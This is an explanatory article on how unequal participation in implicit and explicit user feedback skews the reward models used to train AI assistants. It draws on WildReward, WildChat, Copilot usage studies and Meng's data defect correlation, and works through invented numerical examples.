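# Selection bias in which users supply implicit feedback to AI assistants

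## How user reactions become training data

Developers make AI assistants such as ChatGPT by further training language models to give answers that people find useful. Some of the evidence for that training comes from what users do after they read an answer. Implicit feedback is evidence of an answer's quality that developers infer from ordinary behaviour, such as editing, copying, regenerating or correcting the answer. Explicit feedback is a judgment that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. A "reaction" here is any recorded event of either kind that is tied to a particular answer.

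Some users react much more often than others. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the cases a developer observes differ systematically from those the developer wants to know about. People who edit, correct and complain may not want the same things as people who read an answer and close the window.

Users can give implicit feedback without meaning to rate an answer. For example, a doctor changes a dose in a visit note that an assistant drafted, then signs it (an edit). A job applicant dislikes a cover letter and presses the button for a new version (a regeneration). A programmer gets code in the wrong language and types that she had asked for Python (a corrective follow-up). Each action leaves a record from which a developer can infer that the answer fell short.

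Developers commonly use such records to train a reward model, which predicts how well users would receive an answer. Its scores then steer the assistant's training. The alignment target is whatever the training process pushes the assistant to satisfy, which may differ from what the developer intended. If most of the reactions come from programmers, the target leans towards programmers' tastes, regardless of who else uses the product.

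### One pipeline, step by step

Researchers had noticed the value of the user's next message before ChatGPT existed. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that a classifier could detect satisfaction with about 75% accuracy from the conversation and the chatbot's reply alone, and with about 95% accuracy when it also had the next human message. The gain was smaller on data from ordinary users, who weren't required to write feedback after a bad reply.

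In *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues used this idea to build a reward model from WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. WildChat users got free access to the models in exchange for sharing their conversations (Liu, Zhang and Choi, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025).

Peng and colleagues first discarded much of the log. They kept only English and Chinese conversations, and dropped requests that involved images, outside tools or a document from outside the chat, along with histories of more than 20 turns and very short messages. A separate language model then classified each user's next message by what it implied about the previous answer. In a trial on 10,000 follow-ups, the classifier, instructed to count only strong and explicit evidence, labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a hand check of 200 cases, about 86% of the neutral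 messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The rest were relevant follow-up questions, which might or might not signal approval.

The researchers used five levels for the full dataset: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They instructed the classifier to choose "neutral" when in doubt, but when a message was unclear, they also allowed it to evaluate the answer itself and raise the label for a good answer or lower it for a poor one. Labels assigned this way reflect the classifier's assessment of the answer rather than the user's.

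The researchers then made two corrections to the labels. The first relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user had reacted positively within two turns of it on much the same topic. This added about 12,310 cases to the positive group, an increase of 29%. To support this step, the researchers checked 20 cases and found that 90% fitted the assumption. The second correction dealt with users who complained after the assistant had rightly refused a harmful request. It changed only 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000 cases, but when the researchers left it out, the smaller of their two reward models fell from 90.4% to 28.5% accuracy on test items where refusing was the correct choice.

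Those 186,000 cases remained after the researchers discarded everything still neutral. By their figures, positive labels make up just under 30% of the final set, although clear approval accounted for 1% of follow-ups in the trial. Many of the positive labels therefore seem to come from the broader category of "engagement" and from the rescue step.

The last stage is the reward model. Each case has an input x, consisting of the conversation so far, the request and the answer, and a label y from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The model learns three probabilities: that the label exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2 and that it exceeds 3. Its score is

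R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x),

which equals the expected label. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method, ordinal regression, respects the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal in size.

The user's follow-up message supplies the label but is not part of the input x. The trained model can therefore score any answer, including answers to people who never react, but it scores them using patterns learned from people who did.

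The resulting reward model works by the usual measures. Its larger version scored 69.7% on the hardest level of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%, though most of the eight beat the larger version on another test, RewardBench. Peng and colleagues also used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Reward models trained on the same amount of data did consistently better when the data came from ten times as many users. None of these tests measures how well the scores fit people who leave no reaction. Even the researchers' own held-out test, 948 WildChat cases, came from users whose follow-ups judged the answer they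 had received.

### How few follow-ups carry a signal

Estimates of how much usable feedback a chat log contains vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things as feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant inside the company. These users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. Automatic analysis of their prompts found sentiment in about 8% of them (7% negative, 1% positive). About a third of the conversations had only one prompt, so there was no follow-up to analyse.

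The same limit appears in a much larger public log. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, began with a million conversations, and only 334,319 were long enough to contain any feedback. They looked for five kinds of message:

- the user repeats or rephrases the request
- the user points out an error and says how to fix it ("No, I wanted...")
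- the user points out an error and leaves it there ("That's incorrect")
- the user asks for something the answer should have included
- the user approves ("Thank you!")

Reading a sample by hand, they found at least one such message in 77 of 223 conversations. Their automatic method extracted 173,859 examples from the full log, with about 15 negatives for every positive. In the hand-checked sample, only 43% of what the method flagged matched the human annotation. The imbalance did not surprise them, since users may get a better answer by correcting an assistant but gain very little by thanking it.

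Liu and colleagues reach a far higher figure with the same five categories. They labelled every user turn in 109 conversations and counted most later turns as feedback, including 85 of the 86 WildChat turns from the fifth onward. For instance, they treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. Peng and colleagues' classifier would probably have left many such messages in the neutral category. The 18% in Peng and colleagues' trial is best read as the share of follow-ups with a clear verdict. A looser reading yields more data but requires more guesswork.

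### Why developers want the data anyway

Explicit ratings are scarcer still. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings annoy people. Paid annotators are expensive and judge tasks that are not their own. Search engines and recommender systems faced the same problem and relied on clicks, but users of chat assistants rarely click on anything. Chang and colleagues tested mouse and eye movements as a substitute. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting which of two answers a user preferred to 64%, from 55% with the text alone.

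Live feedback is also more realistic than simulated feedback. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but finds it much harder to simulate the programmer. Their system therefore turns billions of tokens of real interaction into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor also reports that its code-completion model, Tab, makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Meta has trained models on the Love reactions that users leave on chatbot replies.

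Until recently, researchers disagreed about whether follow-up messages teach a model anything new. Liu and colleagues had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from scratch. When a reward model compared the two versions without seeing the complaint, the one that used the complaint won only 19% of the time. The researchers concluded that such feedback was a noisy learning signal.

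Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of that disappointment to the scoring. They took 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that should apply to anyone with the same question, and asked two models to revise the answers with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, and the smaller model in 26% and 53%. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the researchers had a strong language model compare the two revisions. It chose the fixed answer in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's.

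The figures for real conversations call for some caution because the automatic check of whether a revision had resolved the complaint agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A parallel experiment, in which the researchers planted known errors in good answers, provides better evidence. Agreement with the human was high (0.81), and the results showed the same pattern: feedback raised the larger model's success from 86.3% to 95.6%, while the judge picked the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the cases that mattered. The judge picked it much more often (80.9%) for errors that only the smaller model had failed on, so a stronger judge may miss less. Still, if users know things about an answer that an automatic judge overlooks, a developer cannot safely use such a judge to replace the missing feedback of users who stayed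 silent.

### Four points at which users drop out

Between the people an assistant is meant to serve and the reactions that reach its training, users drop out at four points.

1. Who uses the product. People who never open an assistant leave no reactions to it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that early adopters were disproportionately male, though the gap has since narrowed dramatically.
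2. Whose logs the developer may use. WildChat contains only people who accepted free access in return for their conversations, and Peng and colleagues' language filter then removed everyone who wrote in something other than English or Chinese. Commercial products have consent settings and contract terms that do similar work.
3. Who reacts. Someone who asks one question and leaves supplies no follow-up, while a small number of heavy users, whose active days or conversations far exceed the median, can supply a great many. Research samples may sharpen this tilt: Nam and colleagues studied only developers with more than ten requests in nine weeks, a cut-off they based on the median.
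4. Who is still there later. In the same Google study, users who did not come back in the second month had written more negative prompts in the first. The correlation between sentiment and returning was weak (0.15), and it does not show that bad answers drove anyone away. But if they did, the next round of data will contain fewer of the people with most to complain about.

Modest differences at each of the four steps can produce a large difference overall, because the chances multiply. If one group of people is 20% less likely than another to get past each step, it will end up with about 41% as many recorded reactions per person (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although no single step looks badly skewed.

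Survey researchers have long distinguished representation errors from measurement errors. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies this distinction to data from online platforms, where representation errors concern whose behaviour the data contain and measurement errors concern what that behaviour means. The four points above all concern representation.

User reactions can also contain large measurement errors. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters in which clinicians had corrected notes drafted by an AI product. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change based on information the model never had, such as an unrecorded conversation with the patient. Such an edit does not show that the draft was poorly written, and in the paper's experiments on partly simulated data, training on unfiltered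 edits made a model add more unsupported content. Praise can also mislead, as Liu and colleagues found when users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Better classification can reduce mistakes of this kind, as Peng and colleagues' 572 corrected labels did, but it does not change which users give feedback. Even a classifier that labeled every message in WildChat correctly would have no reaction to label from a person who asked one question, got a poor answer and did not return.

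## How unequal participation changes the learned reward

A developer trains a reward model by minimising a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from users' recorded reactions. The loss usually has one term per reaction, so a person who reacts 50 times adds 50 terms and a person who never reacts adds none. Heavy users therefore get more weight, even if the developer never decided that they should.

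### The weight each user receives

Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles, A and B, and each reaction shows which style the user prefers. User i receives n_i answers and reacts to each with probability e_i, the user's propensity. A share p_i of those reactions favours A. The expected number of reactions from this user is then w_i = n_i × e_i. A reward model that cannot tell users apart has to predict the same probability q of favouring A for everyone, and its expected loss is

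L(q) = −Σ w_i [p_i log q + (1 − p_i) log(1 − q)].

Setting the slope of this function to zero gives the value of q with the lowest loss:

q = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i.

The model therefore learns a weighted average of users' approval, where each user's weight is the number of answers received times the propensity to react. The gap between this figure and the plain average over users is

q − mean(p) = Cov(w, p) / mean(w),

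where Cov(w, p) is the covariance, which is positive when users with large weights tend to favour A and negative when they tend to favour B. Unequal participation does no harm to the average if the covariance is zero. Heavy and light users probably agree on whether a sum is correct, for instance, and then it hardly matters who reports the mistake. They may well disagree about how long an explanation should be.

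Correcting for propensity alone would not make users count equally. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal loss that includes every pair of prompt and answer once, whether or not the user reacted. This removes e_i from the weight but leaves n_i, so a person who received 200 answers still counts 20 times as much as one who received ten.

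### An example with 1,000 users

The following figures are invented, but the reaction rates are of the same order of magnitude as in Nam and colleagues' study, where developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. Within each group, users react at the same rate whether or not they like the answer.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
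| Answers per user | 200 | 10 | |
| Answers received | 10,000 | 9,500 | 19,500 |
| Share of answers that draw a reaction | 4% | 1% | |
| Reactions | 400 | 95 | 495 |
| Share preferring style A | 80% | 30% | |

Heavy users make up 5% of users and supply 81% of the reactions. A heavy user leaves eight reactions on average, and a light user leaves 0.1. A heavy user therefore has 80 times the weight of a light user, because heavy users receive 20 times as many answers and are four times as likely to react to each one.

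Approval of A is 32.5% if the developer counts users (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 30%), 55.6% if the developer counts answers, and 70.4% if the developer counts reactions. A developer who looks only at the reactions would conclude that users prefer A by more than two to one, when about two thirds of them prefer B.

The average over answers has some justification, since heavy users do more with the product and a poor style wastes more of their time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether training should aim at average utility, a subgroup's utility, each person's own utility or some more robust aggregate. The average over reactions is harder to justify because it gives people extra influence for pressing buttons and typing complaints, which is an accident of how the developer collects the data. Reweighting the reactions can restore either of the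 other two averages if the developer knows the weights.

### From approval to the assistant's behaviour

A reward model outputs scores, so the 70.4% has to become a difference between two scores. Most reward models trained on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

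Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of preferring A. This does not determine r_A and r_B separately because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the example, the difference is +0.87 when each reaction counts equally and −0.73 when each user counts equally, so the first reward model would steer the assistant toward A and the second toward B.

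Developers rarely train an assistant to maximise reward without restraint, because the result can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the standard objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(π ; π_ref).

Here π is the new model's probability distribution over answers and π_ref is the starting model's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which equals zero when they are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

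π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If the starting model chooses A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of choosing A over B are exp((r_A − r_B) / β), which equals (q / (1 − q))^(1/β). With β = 0.5, this is the square of q / (1 − q). Under reaction weights, q / (1 − q) is 2.38, so the trained model's odds are 5.66.

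| What counts equally | Approval of A | Reward difference | How often the trained assistant chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 32.5% | −0.73 | 19% |
| Each answer | 55.6% | +0.23 | 61% |
| Each reaction | 70.4% | +0.87 | 85% |

Under reaction weights, light users get the style they prefer 36% of the time and heavy users get theirs 71% of the time. Under user weights, light users get theirs 62% of the time and heavy users 31%. One group loses out either way because a single assistant serves people who want different things, but under reaction weights that group is the light users, who make up 95% of all users.

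A smaller β widens the gap between weighting by reaction and weighting by user. At β = 1, the assistant would choose A about 70% of the time under reaction weights, matching the share of reactions that favour it. At β = 0.1, it would choose A more than 99.9% of the time under reaction weights and less than 0.1% of the time under user weights. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and real assistants choose among far more than two answers, so these percentages indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

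### Why more reactions do not help

If the product grew to a million users in the same proportions, the developer would have 495,000 reactions, and 70.4% of them would still favour A. The larger sample would reduce the margin of error to almost nothing without correcting the bias.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows how much a sample of this kind is worth. For any sample from a finite population,

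sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between whether a case enters the sample and the value of that case. Meng calls it the data defect correlation, and it measures the quality of the data. The fraction f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as the recorded values are correct.

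Suppose 1% of users react, opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split (so σ = 0.5), and the correlation is 0.05. The error is then 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 25 percentage points. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 25 points when n is four, so the reactions are about as accurate as asking four people at random. This holds whether the 1% is a thousand people or a million, because the error depends on the number of people only through f. Raising f helps only slowly. Meng calculates that with the same correlation and data from half the population, the effective sample size still cannot exceed 400.

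A correlation of 0.05 is half the maximum possible when only 1% of people respond and opinion is evenly split. Meng shows that the correlation in this case cannot exceed about 0.1, even if every respondent holds the same view. A value of 0.05 corresponds to 1.5% of the people on one side reacting and 0.5% of those on the other, a threefold difference. Much smaller correlations also reduce accuracy. From a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

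In the example with 1,000 users, if the population is the 19,500 answers and the sample is the 495 that drew a reaction, the error is the gap between 70.4% and 55.6%. Solving the identity for ρ gives 0.048, close to the larger figure. The 495 reactions are about as informative as 11 answers drawn at random. The correlation arises only because the users who react most also happen to like A more, even though nobody reacts because of an opinion about A.

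Large surveys have run into the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applied Meng's identity to a survey of Facebook users about COVID-19 vaccination and found that about 250,000 responses a week carried less information about national uptake than ten random ones would have. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that line of work, argues that the data defect correlation does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias, that it can rise without the sampling getting worse, and that it does not help to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The point about trends also matters for assistants, because a developer who compares two versions of a model on much the same group of reacting users may detect a real improvement for them, even if their level of approval is a poor estimate of everyone else's.

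Developers also cannot estimate the identity's ρ from the reactions alone, because everyone in the sample reacted and there is nobody to compare them with. Meng could calculate the correlation for the election because the votes were eventually counted, but developers never get a full count of their users' opinions. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies passive data collection in complex social systems, likewise concludes that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling.

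Meng's result concerns averages, and a reward model in effect estimates many of them, one for each kind of prompt and answer. The correlation can differ between these averages, so a reward model may be accurate about which code runs but very inaccurate about how much commentary to include with it.

### Preference learning with hidden context

The calculations so far assume that the reward model's inputs do not identify who is reacting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the person's identity, the criteria they were applying, and lapses of judgment.

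Their main example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. Richer students gain a little, and poorer ones may not learn how they could afford college.

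This example has two distortions. The first is the selection of customers. If 80% of the customers have high incomes but 60% of the students the company hopes to serve have low ones, a representative set of comparisons would have favoured the grant information. The second would remain even if the customers were representative, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose the information benefits a low-income student by 10 units and annoys a high-income student by 1 unit. Even if 80% of students have high incomes, showing it brings an average net benefit of 1.2 units per student, yet 80% of the comparisons go against it.

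Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in this situation, a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another available answer. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility under some conditions, such as when the variation caused by hidden context follows the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, but not in general. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

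In the example with 1,000 users, this second distortion is tiny. If each heavy user picks A 80% of the time and each light user 30% of the time, the average of their individual reward differences is −0.74, compared with −0.73 for a single model trained on user-weighted data. Nearly all the error comes from the weights. Lost intensity could matter more when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else, as in the grant example.

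Shirali and colleagues show that when feedback from people who disagree is pooled, the learned ranking depends on which alternatives they happen to compare. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user disagree about the best of three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, even with unlimited data. They then estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 of them, and the top choice for 136. When reactions are voluntary, users also influence how often each answer is compared, since an answer that draws few reactions enters few comparisons.

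Pooling can also favour answers that no one strongly prefers. Suppose a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Average reward is higher for long or short summaries, but Shirali and colleagues show that the usual training method would choose medium ones. *PEBS* (2026) similarly argues that reward models that drop the rater's identity fit an average rater who matches no actual person.

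Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this can reduce average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. If users with the strongest possible preference for one answer over another pick it 99.3% of the time, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. Conventional training on a single reward model can do considerably worse. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no permitted alternative would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee.

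These guarantees assume that users are drawn independently from the population and that each gives the same number of comparisons. Voluntary reactions satisfy neither assumption. If a method with the best possible distortion were trained on the reactions in the example, its guarantee would apply to a population in which heavy users hold 81% of the weight. Shirali and colleagues argue that the natural goal is the plain average over users, since any other weighting counts people unequally and needs a strong justification. They add that the choice is ultimately social and political.

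Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range widens where people's judgments conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation that the visible text could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two, so the method had detected the conflict without labels. When one version of the model scored answers cautiously, by the low end of the range, it preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, down from 32.1%.

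That would help a developer whose collected reactions show both sides of a disagreement, but it would help less when one group seldom reacts, because little of that group's disagreement appears in the data. If the light users in the example stopped reacting, support for A among the reactions would rise to 80%, and the data would look more unanimous.

### When the skew matters less

The weighted average arises because the model has to make the same prediction for everyone. If the model is given each user's group, the loss splits into one sum per group. All users within a group have the same weight in this example, so the weights cancel, and the model learns 80% for heavy users and 30% for light users. The assistant can then use a different style for each group. The estimate for light users is still less precise than it would be with random sampling. Their 95 reactions give a standard error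 of nearly 5 percentage points, assuming the reactions are independent, compared with about 2 for a random sample of 495 users.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop this idea for groups that may overlap, such as programmers and students. An assistant with user accounts often has some information about its users from their settings or past conversations. Their method trains one model that can use this information, and as data accumulate, the model matches Gölz and colleagues' best guarantee within every group at once. The error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of its members in the data and hardly depends on the number of groups.

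The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. On average, the worst-off group would have done 1.08 times as well with its own best fixed choice, against 1.28 times under Nash learning, which serves the same mix to everyone. The result is encouraging, but the training data came from a random draw of respondents. In the example with 1,000 users, light users make up 95% of the population but supply 19% of the reactions. That imbalance would roughly double the main term in their group's error bound, compared with the same number of reactions from randomly chosen users.

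Brodkey and colleagues also prove that context does not improve the worst-case guarantee when it is unrelated to what users want. Real context will usually fall somewhere in between, and even a fairly good clue may lose most of its value because heavy users carry more weight in the data. Suppose that 80% of heavy users' requests come from inside a code editor, against 20% of light users' requests. Outside the editor, the developer then has 80 reactions from heavy users and 76 from light users, and 55.6% of these reactions favour A. The trained assistant would choose A there 61% of the time (again with β = 0.5), although nearly 99% of the people asking there are light users, if each person is counted by the share of their requests made outside the editor.

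The training data also needs to include each group in each kind of situation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model trained on their reactions cannot easily separate what suits the topic from what suits the expert. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained reward models on comparisons made for either helpfulness or harmlessness, with the objective given as an input. When every helpfulness judgment in training concerned one type of prompt and every harmlessness judgment another, accuracy on the opposite pairings was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. All three designs they tried had this problem. Accuracy improved as they mixed the prompts, and it improved more for designs that processed the text separately from the objective.

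An assistant's users also sort themselves by task. If programmers supply nearly all the reactions to code, and people writing letters supply nearly all the reactions to prose, knowing that a user mostly writes letters does not reveal what that user would want when first asking for code. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes preference data as often collected selectively in this way, and recommends either stating how the missing data arose or giving a range of answers consistent with the evidence.

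Other researchers propose modeling each person separately instead of in groups. PEBS keeps a stable identifier for each rater and adjusts the reward model to that rater, drawing on other raters' data when the rater has supplied little. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples of their choices. Both approaches could stop heavy users from determining the style of responses that light users receive. Neither has individual data for someone who has never reacted.

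## Heavy users and frequent editors

In the example with 1,000 users, a few people use an assistant far more than the rest and want something different from it. The best public evidence on both assumptions comes from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed people who started using it between April and September 2024 and compared occasional users with regular ones.

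### How heavy users of Copilot differ

The researchers measured activity as the number of days on which a person talked to Copilot. This number followed a power law with an exponential cutoff, with most people active on only a few days and progressively fewer active on many. Because a simple random sample would have contained few frequent users, the researchers drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus about 250 with 50 or more, and kept all their conversations. They excluded anyone who had appeared in the first three months of 2024, to catch people near the start of their use. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations, all from the English-language interface.

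This design is good for comparing groups, but it can't show how concentrated use is, because the sample contains as many people with 40 active days as with one.

A language model labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation and judged whether the assistant had completed the task. Heavy users (26 or more active days) held more conversations per active day than light users (1–10 days). They also sent more messages in each conversation and wrote longer sentences, which the researchers took as a sign of complexity. Someone active on ten times as many days will therefore tend to have more than ten times as many turns, and each turn is a chance to react.

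Programming made up 8.9% of heavy Copilot users' conversations, compared with 5.1% of light users'. Heavy users also asked for writing and editing more often, and asked about travel, the home or ordinary computer problems less often.

Heavy users' tasks also appeared to succeed more often. Their completion rate was 19 percentage points higher for summaries, 8 points higher for analysis and 5 points higher for generated text, but 5 points lower for requests to find a website. The labels behind these figures are shaky. When the two researchers labelled 300 conversations by hand, they agreed on only 62% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25), and the language model agreed with one researcher on 52% and the other on 39%. The test sample contained an unusually large share of apparent failures, and the researchers estimate that the model would match them 72% and 81% of the time on a typical mix.

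Many of the disputed cases had no task to complete, because the user typed "Hi" and the assistant asked how it could help. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a rough measure of how concrete a request is. This interpretation suggests that heavy users arrive with more definite tasks. That may also make them more likely to react, since a person who asked for something specific can see what is missing from the answer.

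### The differences exist from the start

A developer might argue that heavy users deserve more weight because they have more experience. If light users become heavy users, today's heavy users show what they will want later.

The Copilot data give little support to this. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Message complexity rose by 6–10% and completion by 0–2%. Changes in the whole user population over the same six months were about three times as large, and differences between activity levels about ten times as large. People who would become heavy users already behaved differently in their first conversations. The population changed mainly because newcomers had different habits from those who joined earlier. Individual users, if anything, narrowed their use, pursuing roughly 10–30% fewer purposes and subjects.

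Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similar persistence in how people phrase their requests. They studied the opening messages of about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users in the WildChat log. Most users settled on a small set of phrasings within a few sessions and kept reusing them for very different tasks. But users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

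The Copilot comparison averages over users, so it would miss individuals who changed in opposite directions, and six months in 2024 may be too short to see slow learning. More importantly, both studies describe what people ask for and how they ask, but neither measures which answers they prefer. The data therefore make a link between activity and preferences plausible but don't establish it.

### WildChat and its most active users

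Many researchers use WildChat to train models and build benchmarks. Peng and colleagues, for example, built their reward model from it. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its mix of tasks with Copilot's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and rises as they differ. WildChat's mix was closest to that of Copilot's heavy users, though the two still differed. The divergence was 0.26 for the purpose of conversations and 0.19 for their subject, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 for light users.

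| Share of conversations about | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's light users ask about programming more often than Copilot's heavy users do. One likely reason is that WildChat's creators offered their chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models and datasets. The service was also free, needed no account and lacked the usual limits on use. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suggest in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push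 the model into producing prohibited content.

Gupta and colleagues also show how much a few people can change the apparent content of a log. They used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release, and it labeled 34% as requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Compared with the researchers' own reading of 300 conversations, its labels had 97% precision and 94% recall. But about 2% of the users in the fiction subset produced more than 80% of its conversations. When the researchers kept one conversation per user, fiction fell to 7.1% of the English data.

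If the estimate of 10,082 users is the size of the fiction subset, about 200 people held at least 156,000 conversations, or roughly 775 each. The other roughly 9,900 users averaged four at most. A reward model trained on every conversation in this log would learn a lot about those 200 people's taste in stories. Capping the number of conversations per user is one possible remedy.

Heavy users can also make reactions harder to interpret. One person in the data revised the same time-travel story, about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, across more than 30 conversations. Researchers who mine chat logs often treat a repeated or rephrased request as a sign that the first answer failed. Gupta and colleagues think that some of these repeats do reflect dissatisfaction, but that many come from users who enjoy reading another version. A classifier that counts every repeat as a complaint would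 therefore make most of its mistakes on heavy users, who supply the most data.

### Who counts as one user

All the figures for WildChat users depend on guesses about identity. The log contains no accounts, only a hashed (scrambled) form of each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A person who writes from home, a café and a library looks like three users, which makes activity seem less concentrated than it is. A shared office network can look like one user, which makes activity seem more concentrated. For Copilot, Microsoft had account logins and cookies, which identify users much more reliably.

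Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state or region when their prompts were very similar, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. This can mistakenly merge strangers who pasted in the same template. Hicke and Tomlinson instead removed addresses that looked shared because they either appeared in more than three countries, states or languages or had more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 addresses they removed were less than 0.2% of the total but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the log.

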